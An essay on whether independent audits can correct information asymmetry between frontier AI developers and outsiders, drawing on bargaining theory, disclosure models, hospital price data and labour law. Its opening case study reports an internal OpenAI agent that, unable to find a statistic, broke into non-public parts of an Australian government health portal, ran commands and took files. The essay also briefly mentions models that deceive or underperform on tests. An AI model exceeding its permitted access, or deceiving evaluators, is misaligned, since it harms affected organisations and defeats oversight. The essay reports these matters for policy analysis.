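# Whether independent audit access can correct the information asymmetry between AI developers and outsiders

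## What outsiders cannot see, and what an audit is

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models or ones close to them, know far more about those models than anyone else who has to deal with them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. The less informed party may be a government, a business customer, an insurer, an author whose books were used as training data, or a citizen who has never used the product. One proposed remedy is independent audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's non-public systems and records, then tells others whether the evidence supports the company's claims. Financial auditors have long done this for company accounts. Audits of frontier AI developers are much newer, and the developers still control most of what an auditor may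 see and publish.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was working as an agent, able to take actions such as browsing websites and running commands. After having trouble finding the figure, it found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence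 that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

The dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Canberra time. As far as anyone has shown, no one knew for the next 54 days. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed, and OpenAI had records of the run but had not read them. OpenAI staff found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which the company began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August.

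From then until 10 September, 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but the Australian government did not. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person on 1 September and the incident did not come up. OpenAI notified the government at 2.42 am on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. Staff there read the email the following afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office was not told until 19 September, so the government was responsible for nine days of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained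 about how long OpenAI had taken and said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

Notice did not remove the information asymmetry. In the email OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On 18 September officials sent the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, a briefing that used nearly the same words and rated the incident "low impact". That same day the agency's cybersecurity team was still going through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Ten days later, OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had accessed, according to both IT-Online and News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI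 may have learned more in between. Still, officials had repeated the company's assurance to the minister while her agency was still checking it, and the assurance was wrong about credentials.

### What developers know and others do not

An incident log is one example of the information that a frontier developer has and outsiders mostly lack. The table lists the main kinds, along with who needs each one and for what decision.

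| What the developer knows | Who needs it | For what decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: whose works and whose personal details went in | Authors, publishers, privacy regulators | Whether to license, sue or investigate, and what price to ask |
| Unreleased models: what they can do and how soon they may ship | Governments | Whether to prepare defences or rules before release |
| Internal use: what tasks, permissions and network access the company gives its own models | Governments, operators of online services | What to monitor and what to secure |
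| Incident logs: what went wrong, when and to whom | Affected organisations, insurers | What to shut down or repair; whether to offer cover, and at what premium |
| Test results, the bad ones included, and the conditions of each test | Business customers, public-sector buyers | Whether to put the model to work in a hospital or a bank |
| Safeguards: which ones exist and how often they fail | Customers, regulators | Whether to rely on them or demand more |
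| Staff concerns: objections, and pressure on safety teams to approve a release | Company boards, investors, regulators | Whether to trust the company's own judgement that a model is ready |

Outsiders do learn something about most of these from what companies publish and from using the products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this is valuable and falls well short. A published test score rarely comes with the precise conditions of the test, and a reader cannot tell whether the result carries over to other settings or whether the company softened or left out worse ones. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have a stake in the remedy they propose. The description of the gap does not depend much on that.)

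They also expect non-public information to matter more over time, for four reasons. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. They may publish less about risks and safeguards to avoid helping criminals and hostile states. Systems in which several models interact will be harder to understand from their final output. And more capable models may give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on tests. The Medicare case closely fits the first reason, since the model was internal and outsiders could not have discovered the intrusion by testing ChatGPT.

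The training-data row also has a current example in Australia. The government refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from copyright law for training, and told them to negotiate licences with rights holders, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A publisher that doesn't know whether its catalogue is already in the training data has little idea how strong its bargaining position is.

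Developers may also be unaware of some of what outsiders cannot see. OpenAI had the raw records of the Medicare intrusion for 54 days without knowing about it. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that developers have a limited understanding of their own systems' risks, apart from any incentive to look away. An auditor may therefore be looking both for facts that the company knows and has not shared and for facts in its possession that nobody has yet looked for.

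### Evaluation, audit, disclosure and the right to inspect

People use these words loosely, and those who do the work may be called auditors, evaluators or assessors. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, evaluate models before release and have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues define verification more narrowly, as confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

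An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A qualified party gathers evidence to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues ask for both evaluation and verification by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want the auditor to examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An evaluator who only tests a model may not learn who in the company read the results or what they did next.

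An audit of Services Australia itself provides a complete example from outside AI. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the Australian National Audit Office examined how the agency protects the private information of more than 27 million people and judged it "partly effective". The audit also found that, of 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An ordinary citizen could not have worked out that number, because it depends on when the agency's staff first knew of each breach.

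Public disclosure means that the organisation itself publishes information for anyone to read, as OpenAI did with its apology of 28 September. The company chose the date, the contents and the wording, so readers have to trust that the account is complete or find another source.

An audit right, or inspection right, is an entitlement under contract or law to examine something, and the inspected party cannot withdraw it at will. If a licence lets a publisher's accountant examine a developer's usage records once a year, on a month's notice, the publisher has an audit right, and the developer breaks the contract by refusing. Services Australia wrote in its 2022 plans for data breaches at other organisations that it lacked such a power. The agency "does not have legislated authority to compel third-parties to share information" when a breach affects credentials it issued. The plans concern ordinary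 data breaches at companies such as the telecoms operator Optus, but in September 2026 the agency was again waiting for someone else to tell it what had happened.

Voluntary access differs from an audit right even when the auditor sees the same files. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The agreements that let assessors work inside developers in 2026 are voluntary access. So is OpenAI's offer, in its email of 10 September, to brief Services Australia and provide "supporting evidence", because it lets the company choose the evidence. The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could decide whether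 to notify anyone of such a breach, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

The distinction between access by right and access at the developer's discretion probably matters most when an audit could find something damaging to the developer. A developer that can end an auditor's access can do so just as the auditor gets close to such a finding, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to probe less well before then. A right of access removes this worry, but it does not by itself give the auditor permission to publish or the skill to find anything.

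### Access, finding, report, action

For an audit to do an outsider any good, information has to get through four steps:

1. Access: the auditor gets to see the relevant systems, records and staff.
2. Finding: the auditor establishes from them whether a claim is true or a practice meets a standard.
3. Report: the auditor tells someone outside the developer some or all of it.
4. Action: someone with power, such as a regulator, a court, a large customer or an insurer, does something different as a result.

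After the second step, only the auditor knows more than before. Outsiders learn only what reaches them through the later steps, and different outsiders can learn very different amounts from the same audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

Access does not guarantee a finding. OpenAI had unlimited access to its own logs all summer, but its staff searched them only after a separate incident in July. The reliability of a finding also depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which they do not think are feasible yet. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception.

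Reports can go unpublished for reasons unrelated to AI companies. Australia's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare incident and on 10 November published its 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted. It did not publish the findings or the review itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australians therefore know what the reviewers recommended but very little about what they found. Officials had worried about control over publication from the start. In September, when staff in the minister's office were wondering whether OpenAI would announce the breach first, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask the company to agree to make nothing public "without mutual agreement".

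Action is the easiest step to overstate. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations include mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that the government should "consider" it, and legislation is not due until 2027. The National Audit Office met the same difficulty at Services Australia, which agreed to four of the five recommendations addressed to it and to the fifth in principle. An internal audit in September 2023 had already recommended that the agency set up a central register of suspected breaches, and the agency declared the matter closed a month later. The audit office has not verified that the work was done, iTnews reports.

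We need to know whether audit access changes what outsiders know, and whether that knowledge changes what they obtain, such as a better price, a working safeguard, a repair, compensation or a law. Either can happen without the other. A publisher might learn from a flawless audit that its books were in the training data and get nothing for it. Australia got an apology, an offer of technical help, a promised task force and a push towards legislation after a late email and a public row, without any audit of OpenAI. As the Australian case shows, outsiders learn some things without an audit. Their sources include voluntary notices, leaks, questions in parliament and their own server logs, and an audit should be credited only with what it adds to those.

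## How the less-informed side loses in a negotiation

In simple bargaining models, knowing more can get the less-informed side a better deal, but it can also change nothing. Much depends on whether the other side is hiding how much it would gain from a deal or how good the thing it is selling is.

### Selling a licence without knowing the buyer's value

Suppose a publisher has a catalogue to license and one AI developer wants it. The licence is worth between $0 and $100,000 to the developer, with every amount equally likely. Only the developer knows the exact value. Licensing costs the publisher nothing. The publisher names one final price, which the developer accepts or rejects.

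At a price p, the developer buys if its value is at least p, which has a probability of (100 − p)/100, so the publisher expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. The publisher earns 16 on average at a price of 20, when it sells 80% of the time, and the same at a price of 80, when it sells 20% of the time. The best price for the publisher is 50, at which it sells half the time and earns 25 on average. When the developer buys at that price, its value averages 75, so it gains 25 on average, or 12.5 if we include the times it declines.

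The licence is worth 50 to the developer on average and costs nothing to grant, so a sale would always create value for the two sides to share. Together, however, they expect to gain only 37.5. The other 12.5 is lost when the licence is worth less than 50 to the developer, which would have paid something for it but gets no offer it can accept.

If the publisher could see the value first, it would charge slightly less than that, sell every time and expect to earn 50. The information is therefore worth 25 to the publisher. Half of that comes from the developer and half from sales that would otherwise have fallen through. The developer loses its whole expected gain, so it has good reason to keep its value private even though secrecy prevents some sales.

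Partial information can leave both sides better off. Suppose an auditor tells the publisher only whether the value is above or below 50. If it is above, the publisher still charges 50 and now sells every time. If it is below, the publisher charges 25 and sells half the time. The publisher's expected income rises from 25 to 31.25. The developer's expected gain also rises, from 12.5 to about 15.6, because it pays no more than before at high values and sometimes gets a licence at low ones. The developer's gain depends on the cut-off, however, and drops to 10 if the cut-off is 80. The possibility of such a gain is one reason a developer might accept an auditor's summary but strongly resist releasing the full report.

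The weak point in applying this to AI is the assumption that the value is recorded somewhere. An auditor with the training records can establish whether a catalogue was used, but it is much harder to determine what the catalogue added to the model, and the developer may never have tried.

### When information is worth nothing

Now let the developer name the price. The publisher has no costs and nowhere else to go, so it accepts anything above zero, and the developer offers a token sum. The publisher gets practically nothing, and would get practically nothing if it knew the developer's value to the cent. (Real people sometimes refuse insulting offers out of spite, which gives them a little bargaining power that the model leaves out.)

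The publisher here has no outside option, which is something it would get if the negotiation failed. Suppose the licence is exclusive and a rival developer would pay 40 for it. The table gives the publisher's expected income in each case.

| Who names the price | Publisher's outside option | Publisher cannot see the value | Publisher sees the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | None | 25 | 50 |
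| Publisher | 40 | 49 | 58 |
| Developer | None | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A publisher that doesn't know the developer's value but has the rival's offer can ask for 70, and take the 40 if the developer refuses. It expects 49, almost as much as a fully informed publisher with no alternative. When the developer names the price, the rival's offer is worth 40 to the publisher, and knowing the developer's value adds nothing. This works only if the licence is exclusive, because a publisher that can license to both companies gets the rival's money either way and cannot threaten to sell to the rival instead.

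Information can still benefit a publisher that does not set the price if it creates an outside option. Suppose the publisher could win 30 in court if the developer used its books without permission, a lawsuit costs 10, and the publisher thinks there is a one in four chance that its books were used. Suing would lose it 2.5 on average, so its threat to sue is not credible and the developer offers nothing. If an audit then establishes that the developer used the books, the lawsuit is worth 20, and the developer has to offer at least that much to avoid it. Authors and publishers with copyright claims against AI developers are in roughly this position, but how much they gain from an audit finding depends on the law, and they gain nothing if the courts decide that the use was lawful.

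Most negotiations fall between these extremes, with offers going back and forth. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, each side loses something by waiting for another round. Grennan and Swanson (2019), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, use a version in which the buyer makes the first offer. With both sides fully informed, they agree at once on a price of

c + V × S(1 − B)/(1 − B × S),

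where c is the seller's cost and V is the total gain from the deal. S and B measure the patience of the seller and the buyer: a value of 0.9 means that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. If both are at 0.9, the seller gets 47% of the gain. If the buyer stays at 0.9 and the seller drops to 0.5, perhaps because it needs the money this quarter, the seller gets 9%. It gets that 9% with complete information about the buyer. A small publisher facing a developer that can afford to wait has a problem that an audit of the developer would not fix.

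### Buying something the seller understands better

Business customers and insurers have a different problem, because they don't know the quality of what they are buying or insuring. *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) studies this with a problem about buying a company. The company is worth v per share to its owner, who knows the figure. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the company would be worth 1.5v per share under the buyer's ownership. The buyer makes one bid, b, which the owner accepts or refuses. Both sides could gain from a sale at the right price whatever v is.

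Suppose a company is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to a buyer, and the buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner accepts a bid only if it is at least v. A bid of 60 therefore buys only companies worth between 0 and 60 to their owners, or 30 on average. Those are worth an average of 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Most people overlook this and reason that the company is worth 50 on average to its owner and 75 to the buyer, so a bid of about 60 should benefit both. In fact, for any bid up to 100, the companies bought are worth an average of half the bid to their owners and three quarters of it to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price on average. The buyer's best bid is zero, so no sale happens and the two sides miss a gain that would have averaged 25. A buyer who could see v would bid v and collect that gain.

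*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports experiments with 123 people who played without money at stake and 66 who played for money. In both groups, over 90% bid more than zero and a majority bid between 50 and 75, although the bids for money were somewhat lower. Including refused bids, a bid of 50 loses 6.25 on average and a bid of 75 loses about 14. Economists call this the winner's curse, in which the bidder succeeds because it has offered too much. Samuelson and Bazerman attribute it to people acting as if the other side knew only what they themselves know. Informed sellers made a similar mistake when they got to name the price, failing to take full advantage of what they knew.

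Practice helped very little. Thaler describes a follow-up in which 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and, after each round, saw the company's value and their own profit or loss. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. In a related auction experiment, managers from construction firms did no better than students, even though they bid for contracts as part of their job. The researchers thought the managers avoided the winner's curse at work through rules of thumb they could not carry into a new setting. If so, an insurer's experience with fire and flood may not protect it much when it writes its first policy for an AI developer.

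Trade collapses completely only with certain numbers. If the company is worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner, the buyer has a profitable bid. If it is instead worth a flat 30 more to the buyer, the best bid is 30, which the owner accepts 30% of the time and which earns the buyer 4.5 on average. Adverse selection still remains, because the owner is most willing to sell when the company is worth least. Similarly, a developer with a bad incident log would be the most eager to accept an insurer's standard premium.

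The experiment also does not allow the precautions a careful buyer would normally take. Someone buying a real company can inspect its books before paying, or make part of the price depend on later results. A large bank might get similar terms from an AI developer, such as a warranty or a right to see the bad test results. A small clinic on a standard subscription probably could not, and would have to rely on someone else's inspection.

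### Hidden quality in a whole market

A whole market can fail for the same reason. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer cannot tell. With the numbers from the company problem, at a price of 60, owners keep any car worth more than 60 to them. The cars on sale are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to buyers, so nobody will pay 60. At a price of 45, owners withdraw more of the good cars, and those left are worth about 34 on average to buyers. The price keeps falling until no cars sell, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

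Akerlof's result requires that goods vary in quality, that sellers know more about that quality than buyers do, and that the owner of a good car has no credible way to prove it is good. Lecture notes from MIT conclude more generally that completed trades may favour the better-informed side and that many trades that would benefit both sides never happen. Part of the market survives when the gains from trade are large enough, and Akerlof's paper describes institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees. His market has many sellers and a going price, so the paper does not show how one buyer and one powerful seller would split the gains.

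Frontier AI differs from Akerlof's used-car market in that there are only a few developers, customers know them by name and can try the product, and many customers buy. His argument still applies to qualities that customers cannot discover by using the product, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack. If two developers look the same from outside and only one spends heavily on safeguards, customers have no reason to pay that one more. The careful developer therefore also loses from the information asymmetry, and it could gain from an audit that customers believed.

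### When both sides have secrets

A publisher may also know things that the developer does not, such as the lowest price it would accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when both sides have private information, some worthwhile trades will generally be lost. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each has a private valuation, the two valuations are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Either side may walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under those conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids or a mediator, can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Each side gains by misstating its valuation, and the rewards needed to keep both honest would exceed the gains from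 the trade.

The loss from private information may be modest. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the possible gain averages 16.7, and the best procedure captures about 14.1 of it. Even a fixed price of 50, which each side can only accept or refuse, captures 12.5. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

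The theorem does not establish which side bears the loss, and it doesn't cover the licence example above. In that example, the publisher's cost was zero and both sides knew it, so a price close to zero would have produced a sale almost every time. The publisher lost sales because it was trying to earn more. Core2Learn's textbook account, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, describes two further exceptions. Efficient trade may be possible if the two sides' information is correlated, or if they can vary the quantity instead of trading one indivisible object. Both could well apply to AI licences, since a book that sells well may also be worth more as training data, and the parties can negotiate how many books to license and for how many years.

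For audits, the theorem matters mainly because it limits how well mediation or contracts could replace them. Where its conditions hold, no mediator or contract can recover the whole loss while both sides keep their secrets, whereas an audit can remove one of the secrets.

### Hospitals that could see each other's prices

Field evidence on how information affects negotiated prices is scarce, and the best of it comes from medicine. Grennan and Swanson (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) studied US hospitals that joined a price-comparison service between 2009 and 2014. Members could see what other, unnamed hospitals were paying for the same products. New members submitted a year of earlier purchase records, so the researchers had prices from before and after each hospital joined. Because hospitals joined at different times, the researchers could compare price changes at a hospital that had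 just joined with those at hospitals that joined earlier or later.

The study's main analysis covers drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, at 508 facilities. The average price was $1,615, but hospitals paid very different prices for the same brand. Across all hospitals and brands, access to the service cut the price by $3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where a hospital had been paying a price in the top fifth for that brand, the price fell by $27. Where it was also buying in large volumes, the price fell by $71, a little over 4% of the average price.

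The savings were so small in large part because hospitals renegotiated their contracts in only about 9% of the months in the data. When a hospital in the top fifth did renegotiate, the information lowered its price by about $76. Across 52 product categories, from surgical gloves to artificial hips, the biggest savings came on devices that physicians choose themselves. Prices for these fell by 3.9% at hospitals that had been paying high prices and buying large quantities.

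Grennan and Swanson also tested why the information helped. Buyers might have learned how low a supplier would go, or hospital managers might have seen which of their own negotiators were slacking. When a new brand of stent came out, the service had no useful data on it for several months, but managers already knew they could check later. The high prices came down once the data arrived, which fits with buyers learning about the supplier. The evidence that managers got more effort from their negotiators was much weaker.

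This is good evidence that information can change a negotiated price, and some evidence that the change is usually small. The hospitals had advantages that many of the outsiders dealing with an AI developer lack. They bought the same products repeatedly, could choose among three or four stent makers for most of the period, and could compare prices for identical products. A publisher can't make that comparison for its own catalogue, because no other publisher sells it, although seeing what a developer paid for similar catalogues would help. The hospitals also saw other buyers' prices rather than a supplier's internal records, so their case is fairly close to an audit of a developer's licensing contracts but only distantly similar to a safety audit.

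Transparency may also discourage discounts, because a supplier that knows other buyers will see a low price has a reason not to offer it. Grennan and Swanson found price rises of about 1.4% on physician-chosen devices among hospitals that had been paying the least, but the rise disappeared when they analysed each price group separately. They caution that transparency imposed on a whole market could have different effects from a service that some hospitals chose to join. The concern is greater when one large developer negotiates with thousands of rights holders, because the next publisher will start by demanding the terms of any generous deal the developer discloses.

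### An employer that says it cannot pay

US labour law addresses unequal negotiations in part because it can require an employer that says it cannot afford a raise to provide proof. In the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956), a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that anything over 2.5 cents would put it out of business. The union asked to have a certified public accountant audit the books. The company refused, and then refused a request for financial information, telling the union, "You have no legal right to such."

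The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on collective bargaining, found that the company had failed to bargain in good faith and ordered it to substantiate its claim. An appeals court declined to enforce the order, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court reasoned that an argument important enough to use in bargaining needs "some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board had asked only for reasonable proof, in a form that would not hold up the negotiations. The Court declined to create an automatic right to the evidence, saying that each case would depend on its facts.

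The law required both sides to bargain honestly but not to agree, so the ruling did not promise the workers more money. The Court noted that unions had sometimes dropped wage claims, and workers had even voted for pay cuts, because their employer was in financial trouble. The less-informed side may therefore learn from the books that it should ask for less, which can be worth knowing before a strike.

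A publisher or hospital dealing with an AI developer cannot invoke the Truitt duty, because it rests on a statute covering employers and unions. A union also has some bargaining power beyond the information it gets, because it can threaten to strike. The principle behind the duty would be easier to apply to AI developers than the law itself. If a developer told publishers that it couldn't afford to pay for every work it trained on, or told a government that a new safety rule would make a product unviable, a similar duty would let the other side send in an accountant to check.

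A disclosure rule modeled on labor law would cover much less than a general audit, because the duty depends on what the company chooses to claim. The Ninth Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, held that American Polystyrene Corporation had to show a union its financial documents because it had clearly said it was unable to pay. *Labor Law*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes an earlier case in which the National Labor Relations Board let a group of employers withhold production and sales totals because they had never said they were unable to pay. An employer that simply calls a demand too high may be able to withhold its financial records. An AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to make fewer checkable claims.

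## Why voluntary disclosure leaves a gap, and when an audit closes it

A developer that makes fewer checkable claims may still lose outsiders' trust, because they can suspect it of hiding something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to make a seller reveal everything it knows. If those conditions held for frontier AI, outsiders would learn what developers know without auditors.

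### Why silence should give a developer away

Suppose every AI developer has tested its safeguards and received a score between 0 (they fail against every attack) and 1 (they stop every attack), with all scores equally likely. Customers pay more for a higher score. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but it cannot publish a false one.

If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 0.5. Developers with results above 0.5 would lose money by staying silent, so they would publish. Customers would then realise that anyone still silent must be below 0.5, and would lower their estimate to 0.25. That gives every developer between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish, which pushes the estimate down to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when everyone has published except a developer at 0, which has nothing to lose by staying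 silent.

The argument needs all of the following:

- Outsiders know that the developer has the evidence.
- The evidence is verifiable. A developer may hold back a result, but customers or courts would catch a forged one.
- Publishing costs nothing. If it costs a developer as much as losing 0.1 in quality, perhaps because rivals or opposing lawyers can use the information, then developers with results below 0.2 stay silent.
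- Outsiders notice what is missing and draw the harsh conclusion.
- They can act on that conclusion, for example by paying less or buying elsewhere.
- The developer wants everyone to believe the same thing. A developer might want investors to think its training data is uniquely valuable and publishers to think that no single catalogue added much.

Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI. In the company-buying experiments, most players did not consider what the owner's willingness to sell implied about the company, and interpreting a developer's silence takes the same kind of reasoning. A citizen whose health agency has been hacked is not the developer's customer and has no purchase to withhold. The assumption most relevant to audits is that outsiders know the evidence exists. Australian officials could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence about the Medicare intrusion because they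 did not know there was anything to report.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye modeled disclosure when outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose each developer has run the safeguard test with probability q, whatever the quality of its safeguards, and a developer that has not run it cannot prove it hasn't. Some silent developers then have nothing to publish while others are hiding a bad result, and customers cannot tell them apart.

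Developers hide results below some threshold t. Those without a result have safeguards worth 0.5 on average, and those hiding one average t/2. Customers therefore value a silent developer at the weighted average of the two groups:

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

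q t²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0.

The table shows the solution for several values of q, along with how many developers stay silent and how many of those are hiding something.

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Results below this stay hidden (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
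| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | None | None |

Even when nine in ten developers have run the test, those with the worst quarter or so of results can keep them hidden. When only half have run it, the hidden results average 0.21, but customers value the safeguards of the developers hiding them at 0.41. Customers also put the safeguards of developers that never ran the test at 0.41, which undervalues them, since they are worth 0.5 on average.

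An auditor could inspect a developer's records and publish only a list of the tests the developer ran, without the results. Customers would then know that a developer on the list has results to publish. For that developer q is 1, so unravelling starts again and it must publish or have customers assume the worst. Because the auditor publishes no results, the arrangement might be acceptable even to a developer that would never open its full test reports. Less specific information also helps. If customers thought half of developers ran the test and a survey showed that 90% did, the threshold would drop from 0.41 to 0.24.

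The list has to be complete, so the auditor needs the raw records of test runs. It should also include the number of times the developer ran each test. Suppose a safeguard stops half of all attacks, but each test result varies by chance between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the best result will report about 0.57 on average. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable evidence and omitting the rest, even though everything published is true. A reader who knows there were five runs can discount the figure.

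A list of tests could also discourage testing. Without an auditor, a developer can run a test in secret and publish only if it likes the result. When q is 0.5, a developer that does this gets 0.59 on average, against 0.41 for one with no result. With the list, a developer gets 0.5 on average whether it tests or certifiably does not, so even a small cost would be a reason to skip the test. Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before their customers do, but the list would work better alongside a requirement to run certain tests.

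### What developers disclose in practice

AI developers disclose much less than unravelling would predict. The most systematic evidence is a scorecard for developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models on which others build products. It was first published in 2023, and the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. The indicators cover, for example, the five largest sources of licensed data, whether the company measures the overlap between its training data and test questions, and whether it discloses major security incidents.

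The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their practices. Seven of the 13 they scored sent one. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand. They then discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. These were still the latest scores in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on them.

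| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Contacted companies that sent a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not requested |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

The rise in 2024 came largely from asking companies to disclose information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers contacted 19 companies, and 14 sent reports. The companies scored disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it had apparently stayed private mainly because nobody had asked for it in a way that would make refusing embarrassing.

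The fall in the average score in 2025 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Still, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, raised their scores under the harder rules, while OpenAI dropped 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

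Companies disclose the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. They publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail about the methods for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model having already seen the questions.

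Dye's explanation does not fit training data well. Outsiders know that developers have at least some record of what they trained on, so silence ought to look bad. Developers more likely stay silent because publishing could invite lawsuits and help rivals, and because the outsiders who would object have little power. Dye's model fits incidents and unfavourable test results better, because outsiders often do not know whether there are any.

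Customers' bargaining power also seems to affect the scores. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. The five large developers in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The evidence is only a correlation among 13 companies, and the effort each put into its report affected its score.

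The researchers scored what companies disclosed and did not inspect internal records. Even IBM's score of 95 therefore does not guarantee that its statements are true, and an auditor would still need to check them.

### How often an audit has to happen

Both disclosure models assume that a developer cannot lie. Audits can help make that assumption true by making lies risky. Suppose a developer gains G by hiding something it has a duty to disclose, or by making a false claim. An auditor comes with probability a and, having come, detects the deception with probability d. The developer then pays a penalty F. Hiding does not pay if

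a × d × F ≥ G.

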